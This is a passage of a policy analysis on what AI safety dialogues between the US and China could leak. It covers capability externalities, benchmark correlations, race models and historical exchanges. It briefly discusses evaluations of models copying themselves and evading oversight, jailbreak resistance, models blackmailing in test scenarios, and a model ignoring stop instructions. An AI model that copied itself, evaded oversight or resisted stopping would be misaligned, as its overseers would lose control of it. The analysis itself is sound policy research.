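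They gave another reason for keeping offensive evaluations private. A country may prefer that its rivals cannot measure their own offensive capabilities well, because this makes it harder for them to plan attacks. But they allowed that sharing could be worthwhile if a rival seemed very likely to cause an accident and very unlikely to use the capability on purpose. They did not judge how often this would be true.

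Guest and Williams also had doubts about their own distinction. They thought a country might reasonably worry about helping a rival build systems that can evade oversight, even if it is unclear why the rival would want them. More seriously, methods for bringing out evasive capabilities may improve a model's other abilities, including offensive ones.

Guest and Williams gave the example of METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems can act on their own. METR had studied whether systems could replicate autonomously, meaning acquire resources and make working copies of themselves without human help. Its researchers recommended allowing for future improvements in fine-tuning and in "scaffolding", the software that connects a model to tools and helps it work through a long task. Guest and Williams suggested that METR's methods might help anyone trying to design better AI agents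 for any purpose.

This objection is strong because escaping oversight takes several general skills. To copy itself to another server, a system has to run commands, find out why one failed, try something else and keep track of its progress. An agent needs the same abilities to repair software or break into a network, so scaffolding that helps a system copy itself will probably help with those tasks too.

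The distinction still holds for weapon-specific knowledge. A test of whether a model knows how to make a pathogen more dangerous may contain information that no test of self-copying needs. But for tests of autonomous action, it matters more whether the speaker describes the task or explains how to make the model good at it. Saying "We check whether the model can copy itself to a new machine" reveals very little, but describing the scaffolding that finally made it succeed could help a rival improve its agents, even though self-copying is an evasive capability.

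### Safety techniques that make models more useful

A safety technique has a capability externality when it also makes a system more useful or powerful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to make models helpful and discourage harmful answers. In its usual form it works as follows:

1. The developer starts with a model that has learned to continue text. The model knows a great deal, but it may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data.
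2. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and people choose the one they prefer. They do this for many prompts.
3. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
4. The developer trains the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from its earlier behaviour, since it might otherwise find strange answers that the reward model overrates.

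In step 3, developers commonly assume that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two responses, A and B, have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer A. If A's score is two points higher, the predicted chance is about 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit people's actual choices as closely as possible.

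Nothing in this procedure is specific to safety. People tend to prefer answers that are correct, clear and relevant, so training a model on their choices makes it a better assistant as well as a less harmful one. RAND added that a developer can use RLHF to promote the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party as easily as values such as freedom and equality.

A general explanation of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would teach a rival developer little today, because the method is public. The rival would learn more from hearing how a company instructs the people who compare answers, how many comparisons it needs, and what went wrong when it set the penalty for drifting from the original model too low. An engineer might think of these details as safety lessons, but they would also help the rival make a better commercial product.

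### From interpretability to cheaper models

Another claimed externality comes from interpretability, the study of how a model's internal components produce its behaviour. Many researchers pursue it to get better evidence that a model is safe. But someone who understands what a component does may also be able to replace it with a more efficient one. Suppose researchers discover that a component searches a text for an earlier use of a phrase and copies what followed. Engineers can then design a component that does the same job with less computation, and test it on that job before they pay to train a full model.

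RAND wrote that discoveries in interpretability had inspired new architectures "in a few cases". The resulting systems were more efficient but no safer. The greater efficiency would help developers with little computing power, including Chinese companies subject to US export controls. Guest and Williams wrote that interpretability research "seems to have contributed" to models that can process longer texts, and cited a paper on the Hyena architecture.

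Neither RAND nor Guest and Williams traced the steps from a particular discovery to a particular design, so it is hard to judge how much the safety research contributed. The Hyena paper is also public. If interpretability helps rivals mainly through published papers, keeping it off the agenda of a private meeting will make little difference. The meeting adds risk only if someone describes a finding their company has not published.

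### Do safety and capability scores rise together?

RLHF and interpretability show that externalities can exist, but we can't tell from two examples how common they are. Ren, Basart and colleagues studied a related question statistically in *Safetywashing* (2024). They asked whether safety benchmarks, the standard tests of progress on safety, measure anything different from general capability.

Their main analysis covered 26 chat models. They first gave each model a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score was the weighted combination of test results on which the models differed most, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation in those results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated,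 and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. They arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treating different groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
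| Human Jailbreaks | resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (cybersecurity) | lacking knowledge that could help with cyberattacks | −0.86 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so TruthfulQA was more closely related to general capability than the capability tests typically were to each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with capability. They warned that companies could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety, and called this "safetywashing".

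Ren and colleagues compared different models with each other, which does not directly measure capability externalities. A more capable model knows more facts, so it may do better on TruthfulQA even if its developer used no safety technique. To measure an externality directly, researchers would have to apply a technique to a model and test its capability before and after.

The results from Ren and colleagues are still a useful warning that discussions of safety may also be discussions of capability. If a benchmark mostly measures capability, a method that raises the score may do so by improving capability. Ren and colleagues thought this had happened in scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. Researchers in that field often used two sets of difficult questions, GPQA and QuALITY, whose correlations with capability were 0.78 and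 0.89. Ren and colleagues argued that many of their methods were repackaged ways of getting better answers. A company that explained such a method to a rival would be passing on know-how about improving capability, even if both called it safety research.

The study also suggests a limit to what RLHF contributes. Some of the best base models, without the extra training that turns a model into a chat assistant, scored higher on MT-Bench than many chat models. The strength of the underlying model could therefore matter more than the later training, even on a test of what people prefer.

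### Later tests of the same question

Ren and colleagues studied older models, such as Llama-3, but newer research has found some of the same patterns. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for their main analysis. They found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with other benchmarks for the same safety concept. The findings held when they analysed models released before and after October 2024 separately.

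BBQ, a widely used bias test, shows how this can happen. In one type of question, a model reads a passage that mentions a man and a woman but gives no information about their strength, and is then asked who is strong. The correct response is that the passage does not provide the answer. A model may choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests.

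Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, and of whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones, were an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests had a strong tendency to refuse more harmless ones too. This suggests that these tests measure how cautious a model is rather than how capable it is.

Wang and colleagues studied AI agents using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They combined two knowledge tests into one score and compared it with how the models behaved. Models with higher scores were better at completing customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60). But the score was almost uncorrelated (0.08) with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, and negatively correlated (−0.44) with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios.

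When Wang and colleagues expanded the sample to about 40 models, the correlation with resisting jailbreaks rose to 0.34 and the correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened to −0.16, but the uncertainty ranges were too wide for either change to be clear. The researchers treated all their results as exploratory. Among their first seven models, those that did better on one safety benchmark seemed to do worse on another (−0.64), but this relationship had already vanished when the sample reached 18 models (0.02).

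All three studies suggest that refusing harmful requests is less closely tied to general capability than, for example, answering truthfully. Lessons about how to make a model refuse are therefore probably safer to share than lessons about how to make it more accurate. This is only an inference, because Desai and colleagues and Wang and colleagues also compared models and did not test how applying a technique changes a single model.

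Guest and Williams chose subjects they considered safer to share by reasoning about what each technique does. They recommended sharing research on keeping AI systems safe when they interact with each other, stopping them from seeking power, and detecting when they behave abnormally. Research on interactions doesn't necessarily improve any individual system. A system that avoids power may be worse at tasks that require influence, and false alarms from a detector can slow a system down.

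These reasons are sensible, but Ren and colleagues found that such arguments were poor at predicting which benchmarks would track capability. They could not test the suggestion about detecting abnormal behaviour because that field had no well-established benchmarks. Guest and Williams themselves accepted that many insights about technical safety probably contribute to proliferation at least a little.

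### One red-teaming example at four levels of detail

How much know-how a speaker shares in a conversation depends heavily on how much detail they give. For example, a developer might attend a meeting on testing, like the exchange that Bessent announced, and talk about its work on cyberattacks.

When a developer says that a red team tries to get each new model to help with cyberattacks before the model is released, it shares no know-how. But listeners may wonder what the model can do if the company tests it for this.

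Suppose a developer explains who decides on its red team's results. The team reports to a committee outside the product division, and the committee can delay a release. The developer also describes a disagreement between the committee and the product division, and how the company settled it. Another developer could use this to improve its own procedures, but not its models.

Suppose a developer hires outside security specialists to test its model, checks their backgrounds and gives some of them a version that does not refuse harmful requests. Most of this concerns management, but some technical details are sensitive. Explaining where the developer keeps the unrestricted version and how testers log in may help an intruder reach it, and listing the internal components that testers can inspect may reveal part of the architecture. The developer can leave out these details and still give useful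 advice on recruiting testers and deciding what access they need.

To explain how it got the model to perform at its best, the developer describes the tools it gave the model, how its software divided a long attack into smaller tasks, and the examples it used for fine-tuning. It also says which of these raised the success rate and which made no difference. At this point the developer clearly starts to share know-how about improving a model. Listeners can immediately try the same methods on their own models and skip the ones that failed. Some of the methods would probably also improve a model's performance on ordinary programming work.

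It is hard to have a useful conversation about red-teaming without discussing methods. If a developer reports that its red team found nothing alarming, a competent listener will ask how hard the team tried, because a weak test would have produced the same result. The developer can answer in part by giving the number of testers, the hours they worked and whether they fine-tuned the model. But two teams can work the same number of hours and get very different performance from the same model, so a listener who wants to judge the quality of the test will also ask how it was done.

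## What rivals can infer about a developer's capabilities

When a developer says it has started testing for a particular danger, others may conclude that its models could plausibly pose that danger, even if it shares no technical details. For example, if an engineer mentions that her company has begun red teaming for help with designing viruses, her listeners may wonder why it started now. Guest and Williams gave this kind of inference as one way that a discussion of best practices can reveal capabilities.

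Their other example is a developer that suddenly tightens its safeguards, which may mean it believes its models have become much riskier. Discussing the change at a meeting reveals nothing new if outsiders would have noticed it anyway, but some changes are hard to see. The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, from 2023, listed measures the company would take when moving from its second safety level to its third. These included stronger security for model weights, limits on which employees could learn certain information, and controls on how staff used the models, all of which would be hard for a rival to observe.

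Listeners can also draw conclusions from what people choose to talk about. If participants from one country mainly describe disasters that begin with an AI-enabled cyberattack, others may suspect that those participants have seen a model get better at hacking. Some advice on running evaluations applies only to systems above a certain level of capability, so anyone who offers it implies that they have such a system. Even a refusal to answer can be informative if the speaker answered the same question a few months earlier.

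### How strong the inference is

Guest and Williams stressed that listeners may draw these conclusions "rightly or wrongly". A developer may start testing for a dangerous capability because a regulator requires it, because a competitor had a scare, or because it wants the test ready before the capability appears. How much a listener can learn from the testing therefore depends on how often developers without the capability also test for it.

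An action is stronger evidence of a dangerous capability when companies without that capability rarely take it. Suppose 20 of 100 companies have an unreleased model that could help design a virus. If 18 of those 20 test for the danger and 48 of the other 80 do too, only 18 of the 66 companies that test have such a model. A rival who learns that a company tests should raise her estimate that it has one from 20% to just 27%. Companies without such a model may be less likely to tighten their security suddenly. If 16 of the 20 do so and only 8 of the other 80 do, a rival who learns only that a company has tightened its security should raise her estimate from 20% to 67%.

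### From disclosure to a faster race

Inferences about a country's capabilities can harm that country. They are not proliferation, because the listeners have not learned how to build anything. Guest and Williams suggested that if a country were known to be strong in AI-enabled cyber defence, its rivals might invest in more sophisticated attacks or compete in ways that do not involve hacking. If rivals learned that the AI systems running its power grid were fragile, they would know what to target. Better knowledge of its military capabilities might also embolden them.

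Disclosure can lead to proliferation indirectly, because news that something is possible can redirect rivals' research, as happened with OpenAI's o1. A hint about an unreleased model would be weaker evidence than a product that anyone can try, but rivals would get it earlier.

A rival that learns it is behind may also work faster and take less care. Leaked know-how can have a similar effect by narrowing the gap between competitors. Anthropic argued in a policy memo that if Chinese models caught up with American ones, companies in both countries would be under pressure to release products sooner and spend less time on safety, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Anthropic was arguing for export controls that would also hold back its competitors, but that does not make its reasoning wrong.

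However, not every laggard speeds up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of risky technology races between states, a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, will not use a dangerous technology unless it catches up. Information about a rival can also be reassuring, since it may show that the rival is far behind. Two other formal models directly address whether such information makes a race more dangerous.

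### A race that the best performer always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins.

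The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. With two teams, the safety levels depend on what the teams know:

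- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose s = µ / 2e.
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x / (1 + e).
- If both teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses s = (its lead in capability) / e.

A result above 1 means complete safety.

Suppose µ = 2 and e = 1, and the leader has a capability of 1.4 and its rival 1.0. If each knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7 and the rival 0.5. Their scores are 0.7 and 0.5, so the leader wins, with a 30% chance of disaster. If each also knows the other's capability, the leader can see that its rival could score 1.0 by dropping all precautions. To keep its own score at 1.0, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.4, and the chance of disaster doubles to 60%.

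The same information has the opposite effect if the rival's capability is only 0.2. A leader that does not know this still chooses a safety level of 0.7 and runs a 30% risk. If it does know, it can choose complete safety and still win, because its score of 0.4 is more than the rival could reach with no precautions.

| Chance of disaster (µ = 2, e = 1) | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
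|---|---|---|---|
| Leader 1.4, rival 1.0 | 0% | 30% | 60% |
| Leader 1.4, rival 0.2 | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. In 2013 they thought AI researchers were close to this state, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Developers can now test their own models, so a leak at a meeting would add knowledge of their rivals' capabilities to knowledge of their own. In this example, that raises the average risk from 33% to 42%.

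A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when that capability is low, but it wins only if its rival's is even lower. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes large risks whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are highly capable. The average rises when µ is large because two close capabilities are then more likely than two low ones.

Guest and Williams summarised the paper as finding that disclosure increases danger, but the paper also finds that public information can be safer than private information when enmity (e) is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking (low µ). When e and µ are both 0.5, the formulas give a 67% chance of disaster if both teams' capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

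### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised this model. Their players are two states racing to build a powerful military technology. As before, each has a capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and they may know neither capability, only their own, or both. But the better performer no longer wins every time. State A's chance of winning is

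P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × A's lead))

Here A's lead is its performance (capability minus safety) minus the other state's, exp is the exponential function, and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If two equally capable states both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one then lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.9, its chance rises to 52% when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20.

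Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated the race with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9. Compared with a race in which each state knew only its own capability, a race in which both states also knew each other's was riskier when m was above 6 and safer when m was below 6.

As in the earlier model, states compete less when they discover they are far apart and sacrifice safety when they discover they are close. In a decisive race, most of the danger comes from close rivals, because a small sacrifice of safety can be enough to win. When luck matters more, the same sacrifice adds little to a state's chance of winning, so even states that know they are equal remain careful. The danger then comes mainly from secrecy, because a weak state that does not know how far behind it is may take safety risks and may be lucky enough to win.

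The earlier model is the extreme case of this one, in which m is infinite and the best performer always wins. With µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the earlier model's formulas give a risk of about 49% whether the capabilities are public or private. At these settings, disclosure adds the most danger in races that are fairly decisive but still involve some luck.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expected decisiveness (m) to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when researchers still have to search widely for an idea that works. AI companies regularly release improved versions of their models, which suggests a high m. But they also use most of their computing power for experiments, which suggests they are often unsure what will work.

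### What the models leave out

Both models treat a company or government as a single actor that calculates its best move, which Guest and Williams considered a strong assumption. A company's safety team and sales team, for example, may react very differently to news about a competitor.

The models also assume a single race with one winner, whereas AI developers release many systems and a company in second place can still cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues analyzed a version in which the loser's precautions affect the risk too. Both states then invested less in safety when enmity was high, because each received less of the benefit of its own precautions.

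In both models, the players also learn each other's exact capability at the same time, which is unrealistic. Someone who hears that a company has started red teaming for biological weapons learns something vague and possibly misleading, and only about that company. Neither model covers this situation, so we can't use either one to estimate how much danger such a remark adds.

Finally, each player chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the other does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) removes this restriction. In its model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, it creates a risk of disaster that would end both firms' profits. When that risk is high enough, self-interested firms can sustain "pacing", in which the leader waits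 for safety research to catch up.

Secrecy makes it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace of development. If a firm can hide its newest capabilities until it deploys them, it can speed up and build a lead before its rival responds. The longer the rival takes to respond, the larger the lead and the stronger the temptation to speed up. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) suggests that when the danger is high, each firm would stop if its rival did, but the race becomes a war of attrition if they cannot monitor each other well.

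These newer results favour transparency, but they concern rivals who can keep observing each other, which a single slip at a dinner does not allow. A regular exchange between governments might come closer. Bessent has described the aim of the US–China dialogue as "moving from opaque to more transparency" (War on the Rocks, 2026). In that case, each side would intend the other to infer some things about it.

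### Overestimates and underestimates

In all these models, whatever players learn about a rival is true. Real governments have often been wrong about their rivals, and Emery-Xu and colleagues gave two Cold War examples.

In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues argued that credible information about the Soviet arsenal might have prevented this race.

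The United States underestimated Soviet progress on satellites, and President Eisenhower gave the American programme little urgency. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 started a race by showing the United States how far the Soviet Union had progressed. Eisenhower made the programme a priority, and an American satellite followed four months later.

Guest and Williams could not tell whether leaks at unofficial dialogues would correct or create overestimates of a rival's AI. They speculated that governments with little information tend to overestimate, because security agencies plan for the worst. But ChatGPT seems to have surprised many governments, so governments can also underestimate.

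Listeners in a live conversation cannot easily check a claim on the spot. A participant who hints at an impressive secret project may leave them with an exaggerated idea of it, much as Khrushchev did. Guest and Williams suggested debriefing participants afterwards to help them notice skewed impressions. But they also noted that some people see clearing up misconceptions as a key benefit of such dialogues. Bessent similarly said the official dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

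### What developers already publish

Developers now publish many of the facts that a listener might have had to infer when Guest and Williams were writing in May 2024. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra. It also paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at that level, as described in *Path to Astra* (2026), and it began the release two days later. OpenAI had publicly linked a sudden tightening of safeguards to a new capability, the link that Guest and Williams feared a listener might make.

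Anthropic publishes similar findings in system cards, the reports that accompany its models. *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Readers therefore learn about both the threshold and a danger that fell short of it.

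A private meeting can therefore reveal much less about released models. Companies' safety frameworks also name many of the dangers they test for, so rivals learn little from hearing that a company tests for cyberattacks. They would learn more from hearing that it has started testing for a danger missing from its published framework.

The main exception is unreleased models, which are the subject of the testing exchange Bessent announced. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* also proposes an exchange on red teaming and other ways to assess risks before release. Participants who draw examples from current work may reveal results their companies have not announced.

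Often the listeners would only learn these results before they became public. OpenAI warned publicly about Astra's cyber capabilities on 7 August, so a rival who heard a hint in July would have known about one to five weeks earlier. Five weeks would be too short to build a comparable model but could be long enough to reassign researchers or start strengthening defences.

Other information might never become public. A company may abandon a model or keep it for internal use, and a government may have military systems with no published system card. Internal security measures can remain secret long after a model's release. Listeners may also find an accidental hint more convincing than an announcement, because a company has commercial reasons to advertise how powerful its models are, while an engineer who lets something slip does not seem to have that motive.

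## What earlier exchanges of safety knowledge between rivals gave away

Guest and Williams, RAND, and Bucknall and colleagues all reason about what could leak from discussions of AI safety, but none of them measures a leak. Better records exist for older technologies. The United States explained a nuclear safety device to the Soviet Union, American engineers reviewed a Chinese rocket failure, and steelmakers described what they told their competitors.

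### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this partly to both sides seeing the benefit. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans, so locks on Soviet weapons protected Americans too.

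It also helped that the early locks were simple, much like ordinary combination locks. An American could explain that the lock should block the firing circuit until someone entered a code, and Soviet engineers could then design one for their own weapons. Neither side had to describe how its weapons produced an explosion, and knowing about the lock did not help anyone build a more powerful bomb.

Later locks were harder to explain safely because designers placed them deep inside the weapon, where a thief could not easily bypass them. An engineer may have to describe the parts around such a lock to explain why it is hard to bypass.

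*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, uses the complexity of a safety device to explain when rivals can successfully share it. A document or a talk can explain a simple device, but a complex one also takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that experts cannot fully write down, so the two sides' experts have to work together closely. That exposes more of the sender's secrets, and the two sides are unlikely to do it unless they already trust each other.

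The United States did not repeat its Soviet success with China or Pakistan. RAND argues that circumstances tended to favour sharing permissive action links (PALs) with both countries, but that American experts had worked too little with their counterparts there. US officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

These cases are too few to show which condition mattered most. The Soviet Union received a simple technology, and its experts already had contact with Americans, while the later cases involved more complex locks and weaker relationships. A long history of contact might not have made a complex lock safe to explain.

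Contact on one nuclear subject also does not guarantee cooperation on another. According to Hecker's *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), the United States and China began cooperating on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety after their political opening in the early 1970s. They later opened a centre near Beijing for training and exchanging best practices on nuclear security, such as how to guard and keep track of nuclear material. People can discuss these subjects without describing a warhead. Even so, strategic competition has derailed official engagement on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats. In July 2026, NTI helped host an unofficial dialogue at the centre to keep experts talking.

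Some AI safety practices, like the early locks, are added to a finished product. A developer can recommend that two employees approve every copy of a model's weights without revealing how it trained the model. But many safety techniques are part of training itself. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, to make a model both less harmful and more useful, so explaining their methods in detail could also show rivals how to make their own models more useful.

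American and Chinese AI researchers have the history of contact that the later PAL cases lacked. Bucknall and colleagues report that researchers from the two countries collaborate more than those from any other pair, and that since 2017 China has been the most common foreign partner for American researchers on AI safety papers. However, most of this contact is academic, so it may not have built much trust between the governments, or between the company engineers who know most about unreleased models.

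### What the rocket reviewers told China

On 15 February 1996, a Chinese Long March 3B rocket crashed 22 seconds after lift-off, killing at least six people and destroying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Space Systems/Loral. It was the third failure in 38 months of a Long March rocket carrying an American-built satellite. Insurers had paid almost $500 million in claims for earlier Chinese failures and refused to cover the next launch without an independent review.

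China Great Wall Industry Corporation, the state company that sold the launches, asked a Loral executive, Wah Lim, to chair the review. He recruited engineers from Loral, its American competitor Hughes and the German company Daimler-Benz Aerospace, along with retired experts from other organisations. They met Chinese engineers in California and Beijing in April and May.

The Chinese engineers had traced the crash to the inertial measurement unit, which measures which way a rocket is pointing. The unit contains pivoting frames driven by small motors. The engineers believed that a wire serving the inner frame had repeatedly lost contact and reconnected, causing the rocket to veer three times.

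The reviewers found problems with this theory. The Chinese engineers had reproduced only the first seven or eight seconds of the flight. They had also dismissed some data from another part, the follow-up frame, as faulty. Those data stayed flat when the reviewers expected them to oscillate. The reviewers suggested that a single break, possibly somewhere other than the inner frame, was a simpler explanation. They recommended testing the alternatives, tightening quality control and adding backups for critical parts.

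Loral faxed the reviewers' preliminary report to China on 10 May, three days after sending a draft. Chinese engineers began testing the follow-up frame about ten days later and had finished by late June. In September, China announced that the fault was in that frame.

The sequence of events suggests that the review helped, although the reviewers' idea was not entirely new. In March, before the review began, China Great Wall had listed a fault in the follow-up frame as one of four possible causes, but by mid-April it had ruled this out. The reviewers showed why the engineers should reconsider it. They helped by offering an expert judgement about where to look, as an AI engineer does by remarking that a published method failed at scale.

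### Was it proliferation?

US agencies disagreed about how much the review had helped China's missile programme.

| Date | Agency | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| June 1996 | Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | the report disclosed no significant missile know-how and raised no proliferation concern |
| August 1996 | Defense Department | the exchange could do moderate harm to national security; the reviewers very likely led China to the true cause |
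| March 1997 | State Department | the information could significantly improve the reliability and production of the rocket's guidance system |
| May 1997 | Defense Technology Security Administration | the benefits would probably improve the reliability of Chinese rockets and ballistic missiles |
| July 1998 | interagency review team | China may have found the cause sooner; its exposure to Western methods of diagnosis was the greatest concern |

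The CIA's review was the narrowest, covering only the preliminary report and only its relevance to ballistic missiles. The Defense Department also examined minutes of the meetings and counted 18 violations in the material.

The interagency team did not think China was likely to use this guidance system in future intercontinental missiles. It was more concerned that Chinese engineers had learned a better way to investigate failures, which they could apply to any missile. One engineer at both sets of meetings was the deputy head of an institute for control devices. China's rocket and missile designers also shared expertise.

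In June 1998 Congress set up the Cox Committee to investigate China's acquisition of American missile and space technology through satellite launches, according to *The Cox Committee Report*, an assessment from Stanford University. In its own declassified report, released in May 1999, the committee judged that China could adapt the guidance system for a planned mobile missile. But it acknowledged that the system would need modification and that China would probably choose a better one if it had one.

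Loral told the State Department that its employees had acted in good faith and that harm to US interests "appears to have been minimal". It later denied that any of the improvements China announced came from its participation. In April 1997 China listed 44 corrective actions, which covered all the reviewers' recommendations. That overlap makes Loral's denial hard to accept in full, although Chinese engineers could have reached some of the same conclusions on their own. Hughes concluded that its employees had made no unauthorised export.

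Loral paid $20 million in 2002 to settle charges of violating export controls, according to the encyclopedia article *Intelsat 708*. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled similar charges for $32 million the following year. These settlements concerned whether the companies had broken the rules, so they are not evidence of how much Chinese missiles improved.

*Intelsat 708* also notes that no Long March mission failed again until 2011. The reviewers were trying to improve reliability, but the launch record does not show how much of the improvement they caused. China had its own reasons to fix a rocket that had killed people and driven away customers. A civilian launch record does not show whether any missile became more reliable, either.

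The main problem was that the reviewers could not share safety knowledge without also sharing performance knowledge. Learning to keep a rocket on course reduces the risk of it hitting a village, but also helps engineers build a missile that is more likely to hit its target. Even without revealing design details of American rockets, the reviewers could have taught Chinese engineers how to find faults in Chinese ones.

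Engineers can sometimes separate what another company needs to know from what they want to keep secret, even when the two are naturally linked. A rocket company needs to know how a satellite will vibrate during launch, but the satellite's maker can give it a simplified mathematical model that does not reveal the real structure. AI developers might similarly give a rival the overall result of a test without the prompts and tools that produced it.

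Debugging an AI system often resembles the rocket review. Suppose a Chinese model keeps ignoring instructions to stop, and an American engineer suggests checking whether its training rewarded it for finishing tasks at any cost. That advice could fix a dangerous fault, but it could also make the model a more reliable agent for cyberattacks. General advice about red teaming carries less of this risk because nobody is diagnosing a particular model. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up could become more like the 1996 review if warnings about an incident led to a joint investigation of its cause.

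### How the report got out

Loral had not obtained a licence for the review, and no US government monitor attended. Two licences the State Department had recently issued for other launches expressly barred the company from discussing rocket failure investigations, so at least some of its managers had reason to expect a problem.

On 11 April 1996, before the first meeting, Loral's security committee discussed the plan. An outside member advised the company to show any report to the State Department before giving it to China. Those present agreed but did not assign anyone to tell Lim. Loral's president later testified that he had understood the report would contain no technical data.

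When the meetings began, a Loral manager gave the reviewers a short briefing on export rules, the first he had prepared for a failure review. He told them that without a licence they could ask questions, accept or reject China's conclusions and discuss public information. The State Department held more strictly that an expert could provide a controlled service even by using public information, if she used it to guide a foreign engineer through a technical problem. For example, choosing the encyclopedia article that solves the engineer's problem may count as such a service.

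The reviewers also had a deadline, because Loral needed to decide by 10 May whether to launch another satellite on a Chinese rocket and Lim had promised preliminary findings by then. Loral's lawyer saw the draft on 9 May and worried about its technical content, but the company had already faxed a copy to China. A Defense Department analyst learned of the report from an article in *Space News*.

When the reviewers met alone in a Beijing hotel to compare theories about the crash, Chinese agents almost certainly recorded them, according to testimony to the Cox Committee. One reviewer admitted that they had probably said things there that they would not have said in front of the Chinese engineers.

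Better oversight would probably have stopped this exchange altogether. The Defense Department said it would have recommended against a licence, because the purpose of the review was to give the advice the department objected to. A monitor could have removed unnecessary details, but not the advice about where to look for the fault.

A government could monitor an official AI dialogue more closely than Loral monitored its engineers. The monitor would need to understand machine learning well enough to notice when a question gives away an answer. Monitoring would be harder at an unofficial meeting, especially once participants continued talking over dinner.

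### What steel engineers told their competitors

The rocket review was an unusual event, but engineers from competing companies also help each other routinely. *Cooperation between rivals* (1987), by the MIT researcher Eric von Hippel, examines this practice among American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap. His 1988 book chapter of the same name gives a detailed account.

Von Hippel chose the four largest minimill companies and six others at random from a list of American producers. He added an eleventh, Quanex, because people in the industry told him it behaved differently. He interviewed managers who knew the manufacturing process, mostly by telephone, and asked what valuable know-how their companies had developed, whether they shared it with competitors, and what they held back.

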